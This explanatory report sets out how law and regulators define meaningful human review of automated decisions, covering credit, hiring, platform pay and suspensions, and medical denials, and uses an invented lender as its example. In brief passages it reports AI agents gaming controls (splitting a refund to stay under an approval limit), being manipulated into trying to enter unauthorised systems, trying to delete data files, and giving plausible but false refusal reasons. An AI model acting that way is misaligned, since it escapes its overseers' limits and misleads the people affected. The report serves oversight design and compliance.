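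The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", but it does not define "meaningful". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. A credit score is profiling, so relying heavily on one makes it harder to claim meaningful human involvement. The government can also make regulations that declare whether particular arrangements count as meaningful, so the legal status of a firm's review process could change even if the process stays the same.

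### The British regulator's draft test

The ICO published its draft interpretation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiggin, the new articles apply under the draft if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no person is meaningfully involved.

The draft gives "decision" a wide meaning, but it excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set. Slaughter and May, another law firm, contrasts a website that accepts only certain types of payment card with software that judges whether someone is eligible to rent a home. The lender's agent is like the rental software when it evaluates an applicant's finances.

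Whether a decision is significant can depend on the person it affects. The ICO gives the example of freezing a bank account, which hurts some customers far more than others. If a firm cannot reliably tell those customers apart, the draft advises applying the safeguards to all of them. The lender cannot tell from an account whether its owner has savings elsewhere, so it should treat all 40 of its daily freezes as significant.

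The draft's account of human involvement is the most detailed part for anyone building an approval gate. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, lists what the reviewer must do:

- review the decision before the firm applies it to the person
- have the power to alter the outcome
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

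This has to happen for every decision, because spot checks leave other people's cases unexamined. A firm also cannot count the work of the people who designed the system as human involvement. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO reasons that designers work before any real case exists, so they cannot influence a particular outcome. The head of credit's sign-off on the scoring rules in March therefore does not count as human involvement in the decision to refuse the nurse credit in June.

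The lender should not treat the draft as settled. Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version in summer 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it will consider when enforcing the law. It collected evidence about agents for that code until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Automated decision-making was one of the six subjects it asked about.

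### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness but exclude detecting financial fraud. The lender's loan refusals therefore come under these duties, while an account freeze that follows a fraud alert probably does not.

Article 14 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A firm that uses a general-purpose agent to judge creditworthiness can itself become the provider in law and take on these design duties.

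Article 26 requires firms that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. Firms must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The Act's logging duties matter when a firm has to prove that a review took place.

None of this requires a person to approve each refusal. The lender could build an override button, train an analyst to use it and comply with Article 14 even on a day when the analyst never pressed it. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each automated refusal that day. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, but no right to have a person reconsider it.

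The AI Act does require people to check each case for one use of AI, identifying someone remotely by a physical feature, such as by comparing faces on a station camera with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration and border control if they consider the check disproportionate. The rule does not cover a lender that compares a customer's selfie with her own passport, since that only confirms that she is who she claims to be.

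These duties were to begin in August 2026. *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that member states' representatives agreed on 13 May to amend the Act. The final amendment moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and remote identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The delay gives the lender 16 more months to meet Articles 14 and 26, but no extra time to comply with the GDPR.

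### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written rules for "automated decisionmaking technology", with duties that apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing and work. A business using such software must notify people in advance and generally let them opt out. In many cases, it can instead offer an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision.

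A business avoids these duties entirely if its approval gate meets California's definition of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret and use the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Many lenders will also have less to do because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

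In Colorado, even good human review does not necessarily take a decision outside the state's AI law. The state repealed its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect and replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, which they can do even when a person makes the final decision. CFO Dive reports that the law excludes software that only summarises or organises information for a reviewer, but not if the software also produces a score or recommendation that materially influences the outcome.

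Colorado's replacement for its AI Act lets a person who suffers an adverse outcome ask the firm to correct inaccurate data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. The state's attorney general must adopt rules by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

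### What makes human involvement meaningful

The definitions all require a reviewer with the authority to reach a different result and enough understanding to know when to do so. Their other requirements differ in ways that affect how a firm builds its approval gate.

| Text | What the reviewer needs | What the reviewer does | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision | Considers all the relevant data | As part of the decision |
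| ICO's draft guidance | Training, and power to alter the outcome | Considers the data and factors behind the decision | Before it takes effect, in every case |
| AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support | Monitors the system and can override or stop it | While the system is in use |
| California's definition | Ability to interpret the output, and authority to change the decision | Analyses the output and other relevant information | While making the decision |

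The most important difference is that the AI Act mainly concerns a person's ability to intervene, while the other texts in the table require someone to have considered the individual case. A supervisor watching a screen of a hundred refusals has not done that. The ICO already made this distinction in 2019, when it wrote that reviewers must "weigh up" and "interpret" a recommendation and must not apply it routinely.

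The Dutch data protection authority's guidance on meaningful human intervention, which it opened to consultation in 2025, gives more attention to working conditions. An employee with full authority to reject an algorithm's result may still fail to do so because of time pressure or a confusing screen. This is the most practical of the approaches because it directs the firm to causes it can change. But neither the Dutch authority nor the other bodies set a minimum review time per case or a share of decisions that reviewers should overturn, so a firm has to justify its own figures.

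Firms' own reports are a poor guide to whether a person is meaningfully involved in their decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's effects, cites a survey in which only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data said they used automated decision-making, rising to 10% among large ones. The ICO suggests that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. In its recruitment study, published at the same time, however, many employers described their tools as support for human decisions, but the ICO found that often nobody was meaningfully involved. Some of the firms that answered "no" may have made the same mistake.

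The figures for finance are also hard to interpret. The draft assessment reports that 55% of financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making in 2024, but that only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. The 55% must therefore include systems in which people still played some part. The figure does not show whether that part was meaningful, and so whether Articles 22A to 22D would apply.

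### The lender's hundred refusals

Suppose that of the hundred applicants the lender's agent proposes to refuse each day, 40 live in the EU and 60 in Britain.

The lender should assume that a person must decide the 40 refusals first. No exception to Article 22 clearly applies, so the approval gate makes the refusals lawful only if the review is meaningful. If the reviewer saw only a score and a button, as in the nurse's case, the decision would still be solely automated. At ten minutes each, proper reviews take six hours and forty minutes and cost £200 a day.

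The lender may have a choice about the 60. It could have a person review them all in advance for £300 a day, or it could provide the four safeguards and let the agent refuse them. If one applicant in ten asked for a person to reconsider, and each reconsideration took twenty minutes, the second option would cost £60 a day, which is £240 less.

The cheaper arrangement would catch fewer mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, the agent would wrongly refuse 60 British applicants over a hundred working days. Reviewers who caught half of the errors in advance would prevent 30 of those refusals. If only one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants asked for reconsideration, reconsideration could correct no more than six. The gate would cost £24,000 more and save at least 24 more people from a wrong refusal, at a cost of up to £1,000 each. People with a good case may be more likely to appeal, which would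 narrow the difference, but many will never suspect a mistake.

British law leaves that judgement to the lender only if the agent does not use special categories of data. Since the agent reads bank transactions, the lender would have to remove union subscriptions, clinic payments and similar entries before scoring, and test that the removal worked. Until it can do that, it should keep meaningful human review of all one hundred refusals.

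The lender should also give every refused applicant a way to reach a person, even though the rules that require this do not apply to a refusal that a person has meaningfully reviewed. If a regulator later found that the reviews were a formality, the British refusals might still be lawful, provided they used no special category data and the lender had supplied all four safeguards. The EU refusals would probably still be unlawful, because a right of appeal does not create an exception to Article 22.

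The legal test also affects actions that the lender does not hold for approval. The lender checks only some of its 250 daily payment-plan changes, and only afterwards, which the ICO's draft would not count as human involvement. Changing what a customer in debt owes each month may well be significant. In Britain, the lender can let the agent continue if it adds the safeguards. In the EU, it can argue that a change the customer requested is necessary to perform her contract. That argument is much weaker if the agent refuses her request, so the lender should give payment-plan refusals a separate row in its list and hold them for a person.

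## Hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal

The lender's agent also changes ten staff shifts a day. An employee who loses wages because of a shift change cannot change employers as easily as a customer can change lenders. Other firms use software to assign tasks, screen applicants, set pay, and suspend or dismiss people. The table lists these actions roughly from least to most severe.

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards | Main basis |
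|---|---|---|---|
| Shift change | A manager approves any change that costs the employee pay | She can ask the manager to reverse it | Good practice |
| Task allocation | A manager approves the rules, not each task | The firm checks who gets which work | Good practice, and the GDPR if the effect on income is significant |
| Rejection of an applicant | A person considers every candidate | The applicant can challenge it | GDPR |
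| Pay set by software | A person decides, unless an exception applies | The worker can get an explanation and challenge it | GDPR |
| Suspension | A person decides | The worker gets reasons and a review | GDPR and, for platform workers, the Platform Work Directive |
| Dismissal | A person hears the worker, then decides | The worker can appeal | The same laws, plus national employment law |

The GDPR entries describe EU law. In Britain, an employer that provides the safeguards in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR can usually let software decide alone.

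### Why an employee's agreement seldom counts

An employee who ticks a box accepting automated decisions may not have given valid consent under the GDPR. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions to Article 22, but it must be freely given, and an employee who fears for her job is in a poor position to refuse. In their 2020 guidelines on consent, EU data protection authorities called it "problematic" for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees.

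Consent can still be valid when refusing does not disadvantage the employee. The guidelines give the example of a film crew recording in part of an office, where anyone who prefers not to appear can work at an equivalent desk elsewhere. The lender could rely on consent to automated shift planning only if it also offered a rota planned by a person, with hours that were no worse. A job applicant is even less free to refuse, since she may reasonably suspect that refusing will end her application.

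The employee's protection therefore has to come from a reviewer who can reject the agent's proposal and from the employee's own right to challenge the result.

### Shifts and tasks

A manager at the lender spends two minutes on each shift change, which costs only £10 a day, but the manager sees just one change at a time. Suppose the agent takes a call handler off a four-hour Saturday shift because fewer customers are calling. At £15 an hour she loses £60, which a manager might reasonably approve. If the agent does this every week, she loses £3,120 a year, yet no single request looks worse than the first. The manager needs to see how many hours each employee has already lost.

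A delivery company that assigns thousands of jobs an hour could not hold each one for approval. It can have a manager approve the allocation rules and then compare what different workers receive. Both steps are worth taking, but neither counts as human involvement in a particular decision, for the same reason that the head of credit's sign-off on scoring rules does not.

The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it is used for recruitment, promotion or dismissal, or to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. From December 2027, employers must tell workers and their representatives before starting to use such software.

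### What the British regulator found in recruitment

Screening software typically scores an application by looking for certain words, skills or qualifications. As the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains, an employer may reject anyone who scores below a threshold before a recruiter has looked at the application.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their hiring decisions were not solely automated, and they generally said that hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

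In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all of them, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though a manager clicked to reject them. The successful candidates in the same round may have had a proper review.

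A firm that checked only its successful hires would miss this problem. It should look at how long managers spend on the lowest-scoring applications and whether they open the candidates' answers.

The study was not an audit or an investigation, and it does not report how many of the employers fell short. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than others, so the problem could be worse elsewhere, but the study cannot establish that. The ICO also did not measure how many rejected candidates deserved to go forward. It cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

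According to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026), employers also did not consistently let candidates challenge decisions, and many had either skipped the required privacy risk assessment or written one that did too little to reduce those risks. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the regulator's recommendations.

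The ICO lets employers choose between meaningful human involvement for every candidate and the legal safeguards for automated decisions. Suppose the lender receives 400 applications for call-centre jobs and its agent recommends 60 for interview. Spending five minutes on every application would take over 33 hours and cost £1,000. If the lender instead let the agent reject the other 340, and one in ten of those applicants asked a person to reconsider, spending twenty minutes on each request would cost £340. The lender would first have to keep special category data, such as a candidate's disability or trade union role, out of the decision.

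That cheaper option is harder to defend in the EU, where the restrictions have not loosened, as Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) points out. The EU authorities' 2017 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to remove the irrelevant ones, but an employer with 400 applications could read them.

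### Whether software screens more consistently

Consistency is a serious argument for automated screening. A recruiter may judge her two-hundredth application by a different standard from her first, and two recruiters may disagree about the same candidate, whereas software can apply one standard to everybody. The ICO accepts that these tools can process large numbers of applications consistently and quickly. Members of the public it surveyed thought automation could reduce bias, but worried that it might introduce new biases, particularly through online behavioural assessments.

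Some of the best evidence predates current AI. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often overruled its recommendations hired workers who left sooner, so their exceptions did not seem to reflect better knowledge of the candidates. But the study mainly measured how long people stayed, which is only part of what makes a good hire.

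*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. Some spoke to a human interviewer and others to an AI voice agent. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% more people still in the job after a month. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups, so the experiment supports using software to collect information consistently, but not leaving rejections to it.

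A consistent tool also repeats any mistake, and a popular one can repeat it across employers. If the tool marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, a parent returning to work could apply to fifty firms that use it and be wrongly marked down by all of them. The ICO therefore expects employers to monitor for bias, and Dechert mentions monthly reviews. The good practices that Inside Privacy picks out from the study include showing managers only the relevant information about a candidate and offering a telephone interview to disabled people who cannot use the automated process.

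### New York City, Illinois, California and the Workday case

American rules on hiring software rely more on notice, testing and liability for discrimination than on a person's approval.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before they use it, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, an employer can avoid these duties if the tool's score counts for no more than other factors and does not overrule them.

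Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may have broken the law, and some may have had no tool that it covered. Outsiders could not tell which, because employers did not have to publish why they thought they were exempt.

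An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect from January 2026, requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It also bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. An older Illinois law requires consent, which an employer must get from an applicant before AI analyses her video interview. A European regulator would ask whether refusing could hurt her application, because that affects whether her consent is freely given.

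California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. An employer in any of these three places could comply with the rules described here without having a manager approve each rejection, but it would still be liable if the rejections were discriminatory.

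*Mobley v. Workday* may extend that liability to the software's supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024, a federal judge in California let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, meaning that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025, the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The case makes it important for employers to establish who rejects a candidate, because their supplier may say in court that the employer's own staff did.

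### Pay

Software rarely sets salaries under ordinary employment contracts, but it often sets the fare or fee for each job on a ride-hailing or delivery platform. No manager could approve every fare. The legal question is whether individually small amounts can affect a worker enough for Article 22 to apply.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that they can, ruling in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement from the organisation that supported the drivers, quotes the court's view that Uber's prices were "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" for a driver's income. The same reasoning could apply to the call handler who loses a shift every Saturday.

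The court ordered the companies to explain how they set pay and allocated work. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, reports that the explanation had to cover the factors in the decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies could protect some trade secrets but not withhold everything. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, since a worker may need one just as much when a person relies heavily on an algorithm to decide.

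Explaining a pay system does not make it lawful. In a Dutch class action, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting fares and allocating rides without human involvement. Consultants hired by WIE, the claimant, estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch sample came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year, while the rest did not lose. If the claim succeeds, platforms will need either a legal exception or a different way to set pay, because a person cannot review every fare.

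### The Uber reviews that did not count

The third case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software flagged suspicious behaviour, but on paper, two employees of its risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that internal protocols required the employees to examine facts beyond the software's findings. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement.

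The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. In the words quoted by Fountain Court (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer, the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The accounts of the case identify four things that were missing:

- an explanation of how the two employees had influenced the decision
- evidence of the employees' qualifications and knowledge
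- any contact with the three drivers, or a chance for them to give their side
- examples or figures showing that the risk team spoke to drivers after a temporary block and then decided whether to close their accounts, a gap noted in WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The fourth driver lost this part of the case. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. The message to this driver had also described the suspected behaviour, while the messages to the other three gave no details.

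Uber could not show that its employees had reviewed the files carefully. They may have done so, and the court did not find that they had never opened the files. A second reviewer did not help either, because two people who look only at the same alert can make the same mistake. The lender could most easily improve a disciplinary decision by talking to the employee before anyone decides, and recording what she said and whether it changed the outcome.

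Uber was slow to comply with the ruling. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties to two of the drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Faragher (2023), in *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers*.

In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber over decisions with even less human involvement. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French data protection authority that received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", including in temporary suspensions. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's reply that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed any permanent closure. Uber also said it had closed only 126 European drivers' accounts for low ratings in 2021. Even if Uber is right about permanent closures, a short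 suspension can cost a driver several days' income.

An employer sometimes has to act before a manager is available. If the lender's agent sees an employee copying thousands of customer files, it could block access to those files at once and leave the employee on full pay until a manager decides whether to suspend her. A manager's approval of the agent's proposal is not enough to dismiss someone. In Britain, the official Acas code on discipline expects an employer to investigate, hold a meeting, let the employee bring a companion and offer an appeal. The lender's agent can collect attendance records for that meeting, but the lender does not let it recommend dismissal.

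### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives platform workers by law much of what the Uber drivers had to argue for in court. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive's rules on automated decisions protect both employees and the self-employed among them.

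A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for consent or for decisions necessary for a contract. Platforms must also employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so. Without that protection, a reviewer who fears for her job may approve whatever the software proposes.

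Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so the limit that Metikoš criticised does not apply. If a platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

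Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported on 3 December in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. Simet and Bacciarelli had named three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, on 1 December. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in the keywords to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

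About half of the remaining countries were debating legislation. The Czech Republic had published a draft and expected its main provisions to apply from January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). In Germany, the chamber that represents the federal states was still asking the government for a bill shortly before the deadline (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

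The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. If an app suspends a Berlin courier's account, the courier can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but the platform can respond, as Uber did, that a person reviewed the case.

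## Credit, insurance claims and medical coverage

A lender that refuses a loan, or a health insurer that won't pay for a scan, has to follow its own industry's rules as well as data protection law. Some of these rules are binding, so a regulator or court can act against a firm that breaks them. Others are guidance, which a firm can depart from if it can justify this to its supervisor. Most of what financial supervisors have written about agents is guidance. The binding rules are mainly about refusals, and several predate agents.

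| Text | Binding? | What it requires for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | No | Human oversight in proportion to the risk |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | Specific reasons, but no human decision |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, through national law | An explanation and a human review, if the applicant asks |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes | A licensed clinician decides what is medically necessary |
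| US rules for Medicare Advantage | Yes | A qualified health professional reviews a denial before the patient receives it |

### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The Financial Stability Board published draft guidance on AI, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in June 2026 and the final text on 15 October. In the draft, the Board offers financial firms a "menu" of twelve practices and says it does not intend to set an international standard. The final practices are also voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). A lender that ignores them breaks no rule, but its supervisor may still ask why. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), an analysis of the draft, the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence how supervisors work.

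The tenth practice is human oversight. Under the draft, people can oversee a system effectively only if they have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The legal tests for meaningful human involvement cover ability and authority but barely address incentive. If the lender pays its reviewers a bonus for each file they close, reviewers lose money by overturning a refusal, even if they have full power to do so. The draft suggests rewarding the quality of reviewers' decisions instead. It also recommends that the people who monitor a system after launch be different from those who built it.

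The draft lists several forms of human oversight, including approval of every decision, intervention only when something looks wrong, a switch that stops the system, and a right of appeal. It gives health insurance claims as an example of decisions that a person might approve one by one, because accuracy matters more than speed, and loan refusals as an example of decisions that applicants might appeal. For EU applicants, a lender can't rely on an appeal alone, since Article 22 of the GDPR generally requires a person to be involved before the refusal. The draft warns that following its practices does not excuse a firm from local law.

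The draft says firms should define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original task. It suggests that one or two people approve payments above a certain value, especially those made with customers' money, and that a person, not the agent, send the instruction to the payment system. The draft gives no figure for the threshold, but the lender could use £100, the amount at which its own calculation showed that reviewing a refund starts to pay for itself.

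The draft also recommends deciding in advance when to change the form of oversight. The lender reviews some payment-plan changes after they take effect. It could decide now that if more than 3% of the changes reviewed in a month are wrong, every change will wait for approval until the agent improves. Without such a rule, the decision whether to slow the agent down may fall to a manager whose budget depends on its speed.

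The final text puts more weight on approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says that firms should set "clear, risk-based triggers" for when an agent must ask a person, and supervise higher-risk uses more closely. A trigger can be an amount of money, a type of action or an event, such as a customer's new bank details. The term "risk-based" lets each firm choose its own triggers. The lender's list of held actions would work as a set of triggers if the system enforces it.

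The final text also drops the draft's recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees" by adapting a firm's controls for staff, such as those in human resources, to agents. The replacement warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent that can approve refunds up to £100 and is told to clear the queue might split a £300 refund into three, which an employee would usually know not to do. The lender therefore has to limit the total per customer as well as the size of each payment. DIGIT reports a case study from the final text in which a life insurance company tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

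The British rule that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee still applies, because it determines who pays for damage, not how to prevent it.

### The industry's objections to prescription

Banks and their trade associations broadly supported the June draft but did not want supervisors to turn it into a checklist. In GFMA (2026), the Global Financial Markets Association asked for wording that nobody could read as requiring human oversight in every case. It argued that, for low-risk internal tools, automated controls and alerts may work better than manual reviews that add nothing. It also wanted supervisors to check whether oversight works, not just whether a firm has a review.

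A firm could cite that last point to justify removing a useless review, but a consumer group could have made the same point, since it also gives a supervisor a reason to reject a review that exists only on paper.

The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) warned that inflexible, AI-specific checklists would slow adoption and draw staff away from more serious risks. They also argued that strict rules for banks alone would push business towards less regulated competitors. Yet they said banks already write policies for their more autonomous agents that specify where an agent may act without approval, where a person must sign off and how someone can stop it. The dispute is therefore more about who decides when approval is required than about whether to require it at all, and the final text leaves that decision to the firms.

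Their letter also says that firms have found AI agents more accurate than people at overseeing other agents "in certain contexts", but it gives no figures. When the law entitles an applicant to human review, accuracy is only part of what the reviewer provides.

The American Bankers Association's *ABA Comment Letter to the Financial Stability Board* (2026) called the section on human oversight "in general very well done". The association wanted sign-off at a level of seniority that fits the risk, and no single rule for banks of every size. In several of its proposed case studies, a person handles the last step. In one, agents check a loan application for completeness and verify the applicant's income, then pass cases to employees for follow-up. That arrangement would help the nurse in Leeds only if the employee looked at her payslips rather than just the agent's summary of them.

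The objections are persuasive for a tool that summarises internal policies. They are weaker for loan refusals, where a firm that chooses its own triggers bears little of the harm if it chooses badly. A supervisor could address this by asking each firm to justify its triggers with error rates and customers' losses, without setting one threshold for all firms.

### What American supervisors say about agents

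American bank regulators have so far left AI agents out of their guidance on model risk, which tells banks how to test and control the models they use for decisions such as lending. The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026. According to the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers, the new version expressly excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use both kinds of AI.

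The exclusion does not exempt agents from the law. If a bank's agent runs an ordinary credit-scoring model, the guidance can still apply to the model, and lending law applies to any refusal of credit. But the bank has no official advice on the agent's other steps, such as choosing which documents to feed into the model.

FINRA, which regulates American brokers, warned more directly in its annual oversight report of December 2025 that agents may act without a person's validation or approval, or go beyond what the user intended. It suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to monitor an agent's access to data and how to restrict what it can do. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's rules already require brokers to supervise their business, whether an employee or an agent does the work.

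State regulators oversee most American insurance. Their national association adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have issued versions of it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for controlling AI, with controls that depend partly on how much people are involved in the final decision. The bulletin does not require a person to approve each claim rejection.

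### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets American lenders refuse applicants without human review, but it requires them to explain refusals. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

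The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in 2022 that a lender can't avoid this duty by using an algorithm too complex for it to understand. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest reason from the official sample form if the real reason is something else. Both documents were guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applies whether or not the bureau currently supports it.

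An AI agent can give almost any refused applicant a plausible reason, such as "your existing debts are too high", whether or not debt affected the decision. A lender can test the reasons in a refusal notice by copying the application, improving every factor the notice lists, and running the revised application through the agent. If the agent still refuses, the notice has probably left out something that mattered.

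An accurate notice lets the applicant spot some mistakes. If the letter tells the nurse that her income of £1,900 a month is too low, and she earns £2,900, she will know the figure is wrong. The notice can't help her if the stated fact is true but the agent gave it too much weight, since she has no way to know how much weight was reasonable.

The invented lender has no American customers, but EU law has moved in a similar direction. The revised Consumer Credit Directive was due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give her point of view and request a review by a person. The lender must tell refused applicants about these rights. Unlike Article 22, the directive also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so it applies to the lender's 40 daily EU refusals even when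 a reviewer has examined each one properly. National law should now require the right of appeal that the lender was wise to offer those applicants.

### Medical denials that only a clinician may make

American health insurers often pay for treatment only if they consider it medically necessary. They may decide this before the treatment (prior authorisation) or when the bill arrives. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is necessary. That person must consider the patient's history and individual circumstances, and the recommendation of the patient's own doctor or other provider.

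The word "modify" covers partial approvals, which a ban on denials alone would miss. If a doctor asks for twelve sessions of physiotherapy and the software approves six, the insurer has not refused treatment, but the patient loses half of it. Similarly, an agent that offers the nurse £3,000 instead of £6,000 has not refused credit, but the lender should hold that offer for a reviewer too.

Other states have written the rule differently, and the differences show up when a doctor simply accepts what the software proposes.

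- Nebraska does not let AI be the *sole* basis for a denial. An insurer can argue that the doctor's click was a second basis.
- Texas prohibits the use of an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", which makes that argument harder.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The click alone would clearly break this rule.

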